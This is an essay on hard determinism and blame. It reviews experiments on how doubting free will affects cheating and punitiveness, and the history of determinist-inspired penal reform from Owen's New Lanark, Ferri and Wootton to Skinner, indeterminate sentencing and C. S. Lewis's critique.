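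Hill also defends the general principle that the real-world effects of believing something about a case are irrelevant to whether it differs morally from another. Suppose he drinks coffee from a red cup in one case and a blue cup in another, and somebody will saw off his arm if he believes that the cases are morally alike. He has an excellent reason not to believe it, but the cases are still alike. Hill applies the same reasoning to a pair of cases from James Rachels. In the first, Jones drowns his six-year-old cousin for an inheritance. In the second, Jones arrives intending to do so, finds that the child has slipped and is drowning, and stands by, ready to drown the child himself if necessary. Rachels thought Jones equally bad in both. It would be absurd to reply that Jones must be worse in the first because accepting Rachels's verdict would make some philosophers sad.

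The principle is convincing, and it seems to help Pereboom as much as Hill. Hill thinks the objection could be rebuilt against Pereboom by considering the people in Plum's own world, whose relationships would suffer if they accepted that he was blameless. But that suffering would be an effect of their belief about Plum, and it would not show that he deserves blame, whether the believers live in his world or ours.

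Latham and Tierney could answer that the effects on the practice matter on a Strawsonian view, because a standard that nobody can meet would abolish the practice and so cannot be one of its standards. Yet people sometimes adopt standards that nobody can meet. Suppose an academy offers a prize for a perpetual-motion machine and then learns that one is impossible. The discovery ruins the competition, but it would be odd to conclude that some of the entries must have worked.

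### What should someone who accepts Hill's view do?

If Hill is right, nobody, including Hill, can fully believe his conclusion, though that does not make it false. But Caruso and Pereboom say they believe nobody deserves blame, and they write books together. They may only come close to believing it. Or they may fully believe it without it having ruined their relationships, in which case we don't need Hill's distinction to protect us.

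Suppose the judge in Karl's case has read Hill and finds the argument sound. Three years in prison would satisfy everyone's indignation, but one year would do just as much to protect the public and reform Karl. Hill says that we need not throw out any of our practices, which suggests that she may pass the usual sentence. But he also says that Karl is not an appropriate target of blame. If the only purpose of the extra two years is to give Karl what he deserves, then the argument she has accepted implies that they serve no purpose.

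The claim that our lack of responsibility doesn't "require" us to give up the reactive attitudes is ambiguous. It is true if it means only that a fact nobody believes won't change how people behave, but they may still have a reason to behave differently. Suppose a court convicts an innocent man by an honest mistake. His innocence won't get him released while everyone believes he is guilty, but it is still a reason to release him, and anyone who begins to suspect it should look into the matter. Someone who comes close to believing that no prisoner deserves to suffer is in a similar position with regard to every prisoner.

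Hill could reply that punishment has good effects, or that people would feel betrayed if the courts stopped expressing their indignation. Both are forward-looking reasons, and the judge would have to weigh them against what two years in prison would do to Karl. She would then be doing what Pereboom recommends, though she would be less confident than he is that she could stop resenting burglars.

Strawson's first claim, that people cannot give up certain attitudes, doesn't rule this out, because a criminal sentence is not an attitude. Parliaments have abolished flogging and hanging without waiting for voters to stop feeling indignant about crime. Strawson himself accepted that we may drop or change particular practices when we find that they do not work. A hard determinist who thinks that people will always feel resentment can therefore keep Hill's account of why nobody is an appropriate target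 of it, and reject the idea that nothing need change. The judge can give Karl one year even if his neighbour stays angry with him for the rest of her life.

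## What happens when people doubt free will

Smilansky wants to leave people's belief in free will alone because he predicts that those who lost it would behave worse. Other skeptics predict that such people would stop wanting offenders to suffer. Psychologists have been testing both predictions since 2008.

Doubting free will could make people both more willing to do wrong and less willing to punish. Suppose Karl is planning a burglary and reads an article claiming that free will is an illusion. If he concludes that nobody can blame him for anything, he may find it easier to break in. A juror who has read the same article may also conclude that Karl can't be blamed, and recommend a shorter sentence. If she has only given up retribution, she should still want to protect other householders. Smilansky fears that people would stop caring about that too and become indifferent to crimes like burglary.

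### Cheating after reading Francis Crick

The psychologists Vohs and Schooler (2008) reported the first tests in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. They gave 30 students one of two passages by Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. One passage dismissed free will as an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads at a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

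In the first experiment, students could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage may only have made them passive. In a second experiment, with 122 students, cheating meant taking money. Some students spent 15 minutes thinking about deterministic statements such as "we are biological computers", while others read statements in favour of free will or facts about sugar cane. They then answered 15 test questions, marked and shredded their own answer sheets, and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer while the experimenter was out of the room. Those who read the deterministic statements took the most money. They also ended up with more than students who read the same statements but whose answers the experimenter marked.

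Because of the shredding, Vohs and Schooler knew only how many coins each group of two to five students took. They later corrected their statistics for this experiment. By the corrected figures, chance alone would produce differences as large as those between the five conditions about 7 times in 100, and psychologists usually require fewer than 5. The planned comparison between the determinism condition and the other four still meets that standard, at 1 in 100.

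Vohs and Schooler concluded that if deterministic messages make people less ethical, it is urgent to find ways of "insulating the public against this danger". They also noted that they had measured only minor dishonesty, and that belief in determinism might have good effects, such as less retribution in the courts.

### Sentencing a killer who will not reoffend

In *Free Will and Punishment* (2014), Shariff, Greene and colleagues, including Vohs and Schooler, tested the more hopeful prediction. They began with a survey of 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more, by 0.24 standard deviations for each standard deviation of belief. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Belief in free will had almost no connection with support for punishment that benefits society.

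They then asked 46 students to read one of two Crick passages and sentence a man who had beaten someone to death. The man would first receive two years of treatment that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and both lawyers agreed that keeping him locked up afterwards would deter nobody. Any further imprisonment could therefore only be retribution. On a seven-option scale where 3 meant five years in prison and 4 meant ten, students who read the neutral passage averaged 3.96 and those who read the attack on free will averaged 2.91.

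Shariff and colleagues describe this difference as roughly halving the prison term, but it is one step on an uneven scale and comes from only 46 people. The students who had read the attack on free will still wanted to imprison the man for about five years, even though in the story prison would do no good.

In another experiment, 88 students read magazine-style articles about either brain research or other science. None of the articles mentioned free will. The students who read about the brain blamed the killer less and chose shorter sentences, averaging 3.10 against 3.83 for the others. Students on a ten-week neuroscience course also became more lenient, moving from 3.41 to 2.91, but students on a geography course moved from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two changes could easily be due to chance. None of the experiments measured support for deterrence or public protection,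 so the evidence that people who doubt free will still want these comes only from the survey.

### Larger studies

In 2020 Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues calculated in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* that the groups in the two original experiments differed in cheating by 0.88 and 0.84 standard deviations. These are very large effects for a few minutes' reading. Small experiments often produce large differences by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than small experiments that find nothing. The Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies, had already failed to reproduce the cheating result in 2015.

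In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) recruited 1,080 people online and had them rewrite 15 statements in their own words. Rewriting deterministic statements lowered average agreement with "I have free will" to 67 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 83 for people who had rewritten neutral facts. Some participants could then steal up to a dollar from a stranger. Others either said how much they blamed a worker who had stolen 80 cents or decided how much to fine him. The statements had no significant effect on stealing, blame or fines. The results are consistent with small effects, but not with effects as large as those Vohs and Schooler reported.

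Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies, with between 162 and 982 participants each, using the original readings or very similar ones. They registered their plans for four of the studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Three of the studies gave people a chance to cheat. The researchers describe their efforts to reproduce the original findings as "largely unsuccessful", and say that even changing people's beliefs reliably was harder than earlier work had implied.

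People who already doubt free will don't seem to behave worse. In four studies, Crone and Levy found no correlation between belief in free will and either generosity or dishonesty, according to Neuroscience News' *Belief in Free Will Unrelated to Moral Behavior*. One of the researchers, who thinks free will is an illusion, wrote on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that worries about maintaining the illusion are overblown.

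### The meta-analysis

A meta-analysis published in 2022 combined 145 experiments that tried to change people's belief in free will. The researchers asked colleagues for unpublished results to offset journals' preference for striking ones, and 95 of the experiments had never been published. The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between people who were given arguments against free will and people who were not. The last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

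| Outcome | Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.09 to +0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | +0.33 | +0.11 to +0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | −0.12 to +0.91 |
| Severity of punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to +0.07 |

The arguments changed what people said they believed, though not by much. The change was 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones. It was also larger when people answered straight after reading than when they did another task first.

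The figure for antisocial behaviour seems to support Smilansky, but it came mostly from small experiments, and larger ones tended to find no effect. When the researchers corrected for this pattern, the effect disappeared. Nor was the effect larger in experiments that were shown to have changed people's beliefs, where it should have been clearest. The averages for cheating and punishment were not statistically significant even before correction. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that these arguments affect behaviour, but added that this does not prove the arguments have no effect.

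The experiments could easily miss a real effect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose belief in free will causes all the extra support for retribution in Shariff's survey, so that lowering belief by one standard deviation lowers support by 0.24 standard deviations. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then lower support by 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small difference, an experimenter would need more than 3,000 people in each group.

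### Does the doubt last?

Someone who has just read that free will is an illusion may guess what the experimenter wants to hear. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, tested this in a registered report, a study that a journal reviews before the data are collected. In two experiments, people who had read an attack on free will still reported weaker belief in it the next day, and in one of these they did so a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questions with the text and found no lasting effect.

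Some of the apparent change in belief may have come from participants giving the answer they thought was expected. If so, most of these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of disbelief in free will, because few participants came to disbelieve in it.

### Free will and punishment in 44 countries

Surveys avoid this problem by comparing people who already hold different beliefs. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, questioned 8,917 people. Participants rated five statements, such as "People have complete free will", from 1 to 5. They also read ten short stories about minor wrongs. In one, a man at a car park keeps extra change he got by mistake, and in another, a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note. After each story, they rated how much the person deserved punishment from 1 to 7, and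 the average rating was 4.33.

People who believed more strongly in free will were more punitive. Within countries, each standard deviation of belief was associated with an extra 0.11 points on the seven-point scale. Between countries, each standard deviation of average belief was associated with an extra 0.24 points. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, religion and politics. Within countries, punitiveness was more strongly associated with the importance people gave to religion, at 0.18 points, than with belief in free will.

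The difference between countries is less certain, because Walton and colleagues could not show that the same average score means the same thing everywhere. They also used another survey to compare belief in free will with national attitudes to the death penalty in 38 of the countries, and found no significant connection. With so few countries, they could easily have missed a real one.

None of this shows that people would become less punitive if they stopped believing in free will. The influence might run the other way. Someone who is furious with the driver may insist that he was free to leave a note because she wants to blame him. Researchers have proposed that the wish to hold people responsible supports belief in free will, though Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, report that attempts to replicate the evidence gave inconsistent results. A strict upbringing might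 encourage both belief in free will and punitiveness. Some people may also choose high numbers on questionnaires whatever the question. Walton and colleagues measured belief and punitiveness at the same time, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even if belief in free will causes the extra punitiveness, the effect is small. Lowering everyone's belief by one standard deviation, far more than the average experiment achieved, would reduce the average rating from 4.33 to about 4.22. And a person who says the driver "deserves" punishment may mean only that the driver broke a rule that carries a penalty, as a referee might say that a player deserves a red card.

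In a separate 2026 paper, Walton and Bastian, writing with Bode, report experimental evidence that undermining belief in free will made people more forgiving of themselves and others, without necessarily making them think anyone less accountable. This is the combination Pereboom hopes for. But the finding may not hold up, since early results on cheating and sentencing also looked promising and became less convincing when other researchers tried to repeat them.

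### Judging a person and judging everybody

Monroe and colleagues think general beliefs about free will have little effect on moral judgment because people judging a thief consider whether that thief was able to choose, rather than consulting their general beliefs. In one of their later studies, changing participants' general belief in free will didn't affect their moral judgments, but changing how capable of choice the wrongdoer seemed affected them strongly.

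This fits what most people seem to mean by free will. Lam and Yeung reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found that ordinary people, especially educated Americans, mainly understand it as the ability to choose according to one's own goals, without coercion or serious constraints. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they also think free will requires determinism to be false. Someone with this view can accept that Karl's choice had causes and still blame him, much as a compatibilist would.

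Information about particular offenders can change people's judgments. Blakey (2017), in *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes*, surveyed 728 people at the National Theatre in London, some before and some after a play about how teenagers' brains develop. Those who had seen the play thought a young offender less morally responsible for an assault, especially a first one. They also thought him less likely to reoffend than an adult. The play did not change judgments of an adult offender's responsibility. Walton and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people became less punitive towards an office bully after learning about his difficult past.

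A hard determinist may be encouraged that people judge someone less harshly when they learn how that person came to act badly. But they treat the explanation as an excuse only for teenagers or people with unhappy childhoods. Pereboom argues that they should extend it to everyone, and the play's audience did not extend it even to adults.

### What a short text cannot test

Blakey suggests that people may infer fatalism from messages that are merely deterministic, so many participants may have misunderstood what they read. The meta-analysis supports this, because arguments against free will also increased belief in fate and reduced belief that the mind is separate from the body. A student who cheats because she thinks her choices make no difference has made the mistake in the idle argument, and her behaviour provides little evidence about determinism.

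The experimenters also measured belief in free will or determinism, not belief in basic desert. Blakey reports that most people still hold wrongdoers responsible for specific acts even when researchers ask them to assume that everything has causes. Few participants, then, probably became hard determinists, even temporarily.

Participants who came to doubt free will still lived among people who believed in it. A student who reads Francis Crick's argument against free will before a test still knows that her friends would despise her for cheating and that her university might expel her. In a society of hard determinists, people would learn as children to protest without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer, and courts would have to justify sentences without appealing to desert. People raised that way might behave better or worse. Smilansky fears the effects of losing belief in free will for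 life, so experiments that weaken it for an hour can neither confirm nor refute his fear.

Researchers could test the effects of believing in determinism and fatalism separately. One group could read that every choice has causes and still affects what happens next, while another could read that the future will be the same whatever anyone chooses. If cheating increased only in the second group, hard determinists would have a reason to explain their view more carefully, but not to keep it secret.

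## Social reform based on determinism, from Owen to Skinner

For more than two centuries, reformers have designed institutions around the causes of people's behavior. Some of their schemes ran for decades, so they provide evidence about long-term effects that can't be learned from a short experiment in which participants read a passage by Francis Crick. Most of these reformers denied free will, but to plan a school or a court, they all also needed a premise about what schools and courts are for.

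### Owen at New Lanark

Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer, took over the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland in 1800. He thought circumstances form people's characters, and wrote in *A New View of Society* that the right means can give any community any general character. He complained that Britain let poor children learn crime from infancy and then hunted them down for it. His premise about value was that government exists to make people happy, including those who govern. Donnachie, in *Robert Owen*, quotes the critic William Hazlitt's verdict on the essays in that book, "It may be true but it is not new", but thinks Owen's practical proposals were new.

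Owen sent children under ten to school instead of the mill, shortened the working day and sold good food cheaply at the company shop. On New Year's Day 1816 he opened an Institute for the Formation of Character with *An address to the inhabitants of New Lanark*. He hung a "silent monitor", a block of wood with four coloured sides, beside each worker. A supervisor turned it to show how the worker had behaved the day before, from white for excellent to black for bad. Owen did not scold anyone whose block showed black. J. J. C. Smart would recommend this kind of grading without judging 150 years later.

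The mills made money, and reformers came from all over Europe to see them. By Owen's own account, theft and drunkenness fell sharply. But nobody compared New Lanark with a similar village, and Owen changed so much that we can't tell whether the schools, the shorter hours or the wooden blocks caused the improvement. His workers may also have behaved better because they knew he could dismiss them. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Robert Owen*, his later experiment at New Harmony, Indiana, lasted only from 1825 to 1828. It had taken in almost anyone who came. New Lanark gives some support to the claim that better conditions improve conduct, but New Harmony counts against the stronger claim that a planner can give any community any character he likes.

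### Ferri and social defence

Enrico Ferri, an Italian lawyer and politician, was a leader of the positivist school of criminology, along with the physician Cesare Lombroso. He rejected free will and wanted courts to stop measuring guilt. In *Criminal Sociology*, Ferri (1905) describes the school's purpose as finding the causes of crime, both in the criminal and in his surroundings, and remedying each one. His moral premise was that a society may defend itself against dangerous people, whether or not they can help being dangerous.

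Many of Ferri's remedies were mild. His "substitutes for punishment" include taxes on drink, better education, popular entertainments and societies to help prisoners. The preface to the English edition of *Criminal Sociology* adds that once punishment makes people worse, it no longer even defends society. But Ferri also wanted to detain some offenders indefinitely, because the length of detention would depend on how dangerous they were rather than on what they had done.

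After the First World War, Ferri chaired a commission that drafted an Italian criminal code based on dangerousness, but Italy never adopted it. Mussolini's government introduced a code in 1930 that kept punishment for guilt and added "security measures" for people whom courts judged dangerous, so offenders could receive both. The Soviet Russian code of 1926 replaced the word "punishment" with "measures of social defence" and allowed courts to apply these measures to people who seemed dangerous because of their past activities or criminal connections. Determinism does not require such a law, but a right of social defence needs other rights to limit it.

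### Wootton on what a trial is for

Barbara Wootton, an English social scientist and magistrate, reached similar conclusions. She took no side on whether determinism is true, as Carl Knight (2010) notes in *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility*, but argued that nobody can reliably tell who could have obeyed the law and who could not.

One of Wootton's examples, described by Matravers and Cocoru in *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*, was a man called Byrne, who killed a young woman at a hostel and mutilated her body. Byrne had violent sexual desires that he found difficult or impossible to control, and part of the evidence for this was the horror of the killing itself. The appeal court accepted that no science could prove the step from "he did not resist his impulse" to "he could not resist his impulse", and left the question to the jury's common sense. Wootton thought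 this an impossible task.

Wootton's argument rested on the value judgment that criminal courts should prevent harm. *Crime and The Criminal Law* (1963) points out that English courts convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving in 1961, more than five times as many as they convicted of murder. A death is just as harmful when an incompetent driver causes it as when someone is stabbed. She therefore proposed that a conviction should establish only that the defendant had done the forbidden act. *Mens rea*, the guilty mind that the law requires for many crimes, had "got into the wrong place". It should matter afterwards, when the court decides how to stop the person from doing the same thing again, because a careless driver may need lessons while a murderer needs a different measure.

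H. L. A. Hart replied that some crimes consist partly of an intention. If Karl puts a harmless powder in his neighbour's tea, believing it to be poison, only his intention distinguishes this from an innocent act. A court that wants to prevent murder has to take an interest in him, so it must sometimes ask about a defendant's state of mind before convicting. But Hart was willing to postpone questions about mental abnormality until after conviction, because he doubted that juries could make sense of the evidence.

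Parliament never adopted Wootton's whole scheme, although most cases in English criminal courts already required no proof of a guilty mind when she wrote. In *The Hart/Wootton debate*, Nayfeld thinks philosophers declared Hart the winner too quickly, and compares Wootton's plan to the risk-need-responsivity model that many prison and probation services now use. Staff match their work with each offender to his risk of reoffending and the needs that contribute to it.

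### Skinner's rewards

The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to replace punishment throughout society. His determinist premise came from laboratory work on animals and people. Some consequences make the actions they follow more likely, and Skinner called these consequences reinforcers. Food, for example, reinforces whatever a hungry animal did to get it. His premise about value was that a culture should arrange its members' behaviour so that the culture survives.

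In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) contrasts a slave driver with an employer. A slave works to escape the whip and may run away or attack the slave driver, while a wage earner works for pay and has less reason to rebel. Skinner recommended that parents, teachers and governments likewise replace threats with rewards. The book was on the New York Times best-seller list for eighteen weeks, according to EBSCO.

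Other psychologists tried parts of the programme. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin paid patients in an Illinois mental hospital for doing jobs, using tokens they could exchange for privileges. The patients worked while the tokens depended on it, and almost stopped when they got the tokens anyway. Group homes in Kansas gave delinquent teenagers points for good conduct. In *An Evaluation of Teaching-Family (Achievement Place) Group Homes for Juvenile Offenders* (1982), Kirigin and colleagues found that these teenagers offended less during their stay than those in other homes, but found no clear difference in the year afterwards. Skinner could reply that behaviour naturally changes when its consequences do. The result is still a problem for a planner, who would have to keep supplying the points or get employers, friends and families to supply something similar.

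In a 1971 review on chomsky.info, Noam Chomsky denied that Skinner's political suggestions followed from his science. He was right, because a government could use reinforcement to get citizens to vote or to inform on their neighbours, and laboratory results would not show which use was better.

### Greene and Cohen's prediction

More recently, the Princeton psychologists Greene and Cohen (2004) predicted that the public would come to hold similar views. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, they concede that brain science does not threaten the law's stated assumptions. Courts ask whether a defendant had a general capacity for rational behaviour, and most people have one, whatever happens in their neurons. But Greene and Cohen think ordinary people want to know whether the defendant himself did it, as opposed to his brain, genes or upbringing.

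Greene and Cohen imagine Mr Puppet, a rational man who commits a murder. A scientist testifies that he chose all of Mr Puppet's genes and arranged every important event in his life, and that 95 per cent of the people he designs turn out as planned. The law would hold Mr Puppet fully responsible, but Greene and Cohen expect most of us to pity him. They then argue, much as Pereboom does about Professor Plum, that everyone else's genes and surroundings are equally beyond their control. Few people follow such arguments, but neuroscience could make the point vivid. Someone might watch a film of her own brain in which the neurons for salad outcompete the neurons for soup. Jurors who had grown up with such films would stop asking what a murderer truly deserves.

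Greene and Cohen openly adopt a consequentialist premise about value, and they would keep punishment for deterrence and containment. They allow that we may never stop seeing one another as free in daily life. They compare this to finding our way round a supermarket as if space were flat, although physicists tell us it is curved. Only people who launch spacecraft need the more accurate theory, and Greene and Cohen think that legislators, and courts deciding whether to execute someone, are in the same position.

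The legal scholar Stephen Morse (2004), in *New Neuroscience, Old Problems*, expected no fundamental change in legal doctrine unless brain science radically altered our idea of ourselves. So far he has been closer to the truth. In a 2012 experiment, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues asked 181 American judges to sentence an imaginary psychopath. Judges who also read about the biological causes of his condition gave him an average of 12.8 years, while the others gave him 13.9. Like Blakey's theatre audience, the judges made some allowance for one kind of offender, which is far from giving up desert.

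Giving up desert would not necessarily make sentences milder. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* reports the objection that some of the harshest features of punishment came from people who were trying to prevent crime. We can check this against a long American experiment.

### Release when reformed

Under an indeterminate sentence, a judge sent an offender to prison without fixing the date of his release, and a board let him out when it thought he had reformed. In principle, the length of his imprisonment did not depend on what he deserved. American prison reformers called for such sentences at a congress in Cincinnati in 1870. Many of them were devout Christians who believed in free will, so the history of these sentences is evidence about the arrangement rather than about determinism.

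The Elmira Reformatory in New York, which opened in 1876, became the model. Young men started in the middle of three grades and could earn nine marks a month for work, schooling and conduct. Six good months took them into the top grade, and six more made them eligible for parole, or supervised release. Misconduct sent them down a grade and kept them in longer. A state inquiry in the 1890s found that the superintendent, Zebulon Brockway, had been beating inmates, which he regarded as part of their treatment.

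By 1970 every American state had some form of indeterminate sentencing. The legal maximum usually still depended on the crime, but it could be very high. In California, George Jackson received a sentence of one year to life for his part in robbing a petrol station of about $70. He was still in prison nine years later, when prosecutors charged him with killing a guard.

The system required a board to know when a prisoner had reformed. One who joined a therapy group and spoke of his remorse might have been sincere, or might have just wanted to be released. Prisoners who refused to take part fared worse. In 1966, Edward McNeil received a sentence of up to five years in Maryland, and the court sent him to an institution where psychiatrists were to decide whether to hold him indefinitely. He would not talk to them, so they could not complete their report, and the institution kept him after the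 five years ended. The US Supreme Court ordered his release in 1972.

People turned against the system for different reasons. In *Struggle for Justice* (1971), the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, argued that it gave officials far too much power over prisoners. The federal judge Marvin Frankel complained in *Criminal Sentences* (1973) that similar offenders received very different terms. Conservatives thought boards were too lenient, and the rate of violent crime recorded by police tripled between 1960 and 1975.

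*What Works?* (Martinson, 1974) provided the best-known evidence, drawing on 231 studies of attempts to reform offenders. It concluded that, with few exceptions, these attempts had no appreciable effect on reoffending. Many of the programmes were weak and many of the studies were poor, and by 1979 Martinson had withdrawn this sweeping conclusion. But the article undermined the reason for keeping people in prison until treatment worked.

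Maine abolished parole in 1975. The following year California passed a law that fixed terms for most crimes and declared that the purpose of imprisonment was punishment. By the end of 2000, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, sixteen states had stopped parole boards from deciding when prisoners in general should go free.

Those who hoped that fixed sentences would be short were disappointed. The number of people in state and federal prisons rose from about 200,000 in 1973 to about 1.5 million in 2009. The return to desert was only one cause. Legislators also lengthened sentences for forward-looking reasons, to deter drug dealers and to keep repeat offenders off the streets. The history shows that indeterminate sentences can be cruel, but it gives no reason to think that either desert or prevention alone will keep sentences short.

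### Lewis on treatment without limits

The writer C. S. Lewis had foreseen much of what went wrong. Lewis, in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, argues that offenders are safer with judges who believe in desert than with reformers who want to cure them. His main argument is:

1. A sentence can be just or unjust only because the offender deserves it or does not.
2. People who give up desert can ask only whether a sentence cures or deters.
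3. Only experts can answer those questions.
4. Therefore, if we give up desert, nobody else can object to a sentence, however long or painful it is.

The first premise is false if people have rights that do not depend on desert. If the police lock up a witness for a month to make sure she comes to a trial, when a telephone call would have been enough, she can complain of injustice without mentioning what she deserves. Hart's rule against punishing people who had no fair opportunity to obey is a similar limit in criminal law. On this view, as the philosopher John Gardner put it, guilt removes an objection to punishing someone but gives no reason in favour of it. The view also answers Lewis's charge that a reformer has no objection to framing an innocent man as an example to others.

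Hart's condition settles whom the state may punish, but not for how long. A hard determinist needs something else to limit the length, such as the principle that detention must not harm the prisoner out of proportion to the harm it prevents. Suppose experts are sure that a shoplifter will steal £200 worth of goods every year for the rest of his life. Locking him up for life would prevent this, but it would take nearly everything from him to spare shopkeepers a small loss.

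The example also casts doubt on Lewis's third premise. An expert may be able to say that Karl has a 10 per cent chance of committing another burglary if the prison releases him now. But technical expertise cannot settle whether that risk justifies another year in prison, and Karl's family and neighbours are as entitled to a view on that as any psychiatrist.

Lewis overestimates the protection that desert offers. Wootton lists maximum penalties that were still in force in 1963. Abducting an heiress carried fourteen years in prison, but abducting a young child carried seven. Damaging cattle also carried fourteen years, while drugging a woman to have sex with her carried two. As Wootton says, these penalties can't have seemed fantastic to the people who devised them. Lewis admits that old penal codes were often savage, and replies that juries refused to convict when the penalties shocked them.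 But jurors who rejected desert could also refuse to convict if they thought the sentence violated the defendant's rights.

He is right that the aim of prevention has no built-in limit. Wootton argued that orders to protect the public from mentally disordered offenders should all be indefinite, because no judge can predict ten years ahead when a patient will be safe to release. According to Matravers and Cocoru, she later gave mainly practical reasons for waiting until someone commits a crime. She thought the crime was the best evidence that the person needed attention, and that dealing with everybody else would be too much work. If officials had better forecasts and more staff, neither reason would stop them from intervening against people who had committed no crime.

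Lewis also feared that officials would declare any opinion they disliked, such as Christianity, a disease and "cure" it. From the 1960s, Soviet psychiatrists did confine political dissidents in mental hospitals. Wootton saw part of this danger at a time when English law treated homosexual acts as crimes and doctors treated homosexuality as an illness. She also asked whether a depressed thief would be cured if he became honest but stayed depressed, or if he became happy but still stole. A court can order him to stop stealing, but it has no right to demand that he change his mood. A right to refuse treatment would protect him better than a theory of what thieves deserve.

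### Who controls the planners?

Owen wrote as if circumstances formed everyone except wise governors. Karl Marx objected in his *Theses on Feuerbach* (1845) that circumstances form the educator too. A determinist can hardly deny that this applies to Owen and to every official at Elmira, and nothing guarantees that their circumstances gave them good judgment.

Skinner gave more thought than most planners to how controllers might misuse their power. He quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau's advice to let a child believe that he is in control while the teacher secretly arranges everything, and comments that Rousseau had unlimited faith in teachers. Skinner says that benevolence does not guarantee that people will use power well. In a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he recommends looking at the consequences that controllers face rather than at the controllers themselves. Time's *Skinner's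 Utopia* reports that he suggested making the controller a member of the group he controls. A headteacher whose own children attended the school, for example, would have to live with its rules. The people under control could also push back, as workers do when they strike, which Skinner called countercontrol.

This is sensible advice, and it helps explain why the indeterminate sentence failed. A parole board that wrongly released someone could expect angry newspaper coverage, but one that held a harmless man for an extra five years usually heard nothing more about it. Prisoners had little power over the people who decided their future. McNeil got out because he could appeal to a court that did not run the institution.

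But Skinner's answer assumes that the people being controlled know they have something to resist. He recognised that the worst system of slavery would be one designed so well that the slaves never revolted. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he admits that countercontrol leads at best to an "uneasy equilibrium", and calls for a culture designed with more than the immediate interests of both sides in mind. Somebody would have to design this culture too, and *Time* magazine asks who would decide what counts as good in a society that can shape its members' pleasures. Elections, independent courts and a free press work without any theory of desert, and they let people keep disputing that question even though they don't settle it.

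### Shaping people and giving them reasons

Even a benevolent and accountable planner might treat people as things to adjust. Critics of Skinner object that conditioning bypasses reason. Skinner answers that giving reasons is itself a way of changing behaviour.

Suppose a child is using a knife dangerously. We could take the knife away, but then he would never learn to handle one. We could let him cut himself, or smack or shame him. Or we could explain what happens when people cut towards themselves. Skinner points out that the explanation works only because the child has already learned to respond to instructions and warnings. He thinks defenders of freedom approve of persuasion because its effects are usually weak, which lets the persuader avoid being accused of control, and that they call it propaganda or brainwashing when it does change someone's mind.

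Skinner is right that reasons have causes and effects, and a hard determinist must agree. But explaining to a child why cutting towards himself is dangerous leaves him able to do more than smacking him does. If he understands the explanation, he can apply it to a chisel, and he can notice if the adult has made a mistake. The smack teaches him only to avoid whatever seems to get him smacked. Brainwashing is objectionable, even if it seldom works, because it can instil a false belief as easily as a true one. A reformer who accepts determinism can therefore prefer methods that leave people better able to find their own mistakes and the planner's. Owen's school could do this if it taught children to ask questions, but his silent monitor could not.

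Rewards can also put improper pressure on people. Skinner asks whether prisoners who volunteer for dangerous drug trials are really free when the state that imposed their sentences offers to shorten them. The same question applies to therapy under an indeterminate sentence. A prisoner might have had good reasons to talk to a psychologist, but the prospect of release gave him an overwhelming reason to say whatever the psychologist wanted to hear.

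### Pay without desert

Skinner's comparison of wages with the whip suggests treating income as a way to influence behavior. A company can pay a skilled engineer more than a cleaner to attract her to the job and keep her there, without supposing that she deserves more. If nobody deserves blame for Karl's burglary, then the engineer deserves no credit for the talent and diligence that made her rich. Most hard determinists have written much more about blame for crime than about credit for economic success.

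The legal scholar Barbara Fried has extended the argument against blame to social policy. In a reply in Boston Review, George Sher describes her targets as a loose collection of practices, from privatising social security to refusing to forgive overdue loans. Fried thinks determinism is probably true, and that it is therefore wrong to blame people or hold them responsible for what they do. She adds that a compatibilist who excuses young children and the mentally ill has no logical basis for excusing only them and not everyone.

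Sher replies that we excuse a two-year-old because he does not understand the world well enough, and that most adults do. He also objects that putting people in charge of their own pensions is not the same as blaming them. This is a good point against Fried, since a government could have various reasons for such a policy, including forward-looking ones. But a minister who refuses to help pensioners on the ground that their bad investments were their own fault is relying on the kind of claim that Fried rejects.

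Sher's final argument is that moral commitment requires blame, because nobody could sincerely urge himself not to do something wrong and then, having done it, think "oh well, never mind". A hard determinist can agree that such indifference would be absurd, but the regret and protest that Pereboom recommends rule it out without appealing to desert.

Knight works out what hard determinism would mean for luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are just only if they reflect what people are responsible for. Luck egalitarians usually leave it to other philosophers to decide what responsibility is, which Knight calls putting it in a "black box". If nobody is responsible for anything, luck egalitarianism still applies, and it implies that no inequality is just, so everyone should have an equal share. Retributivism would similarly imply that the state should punish nobody.

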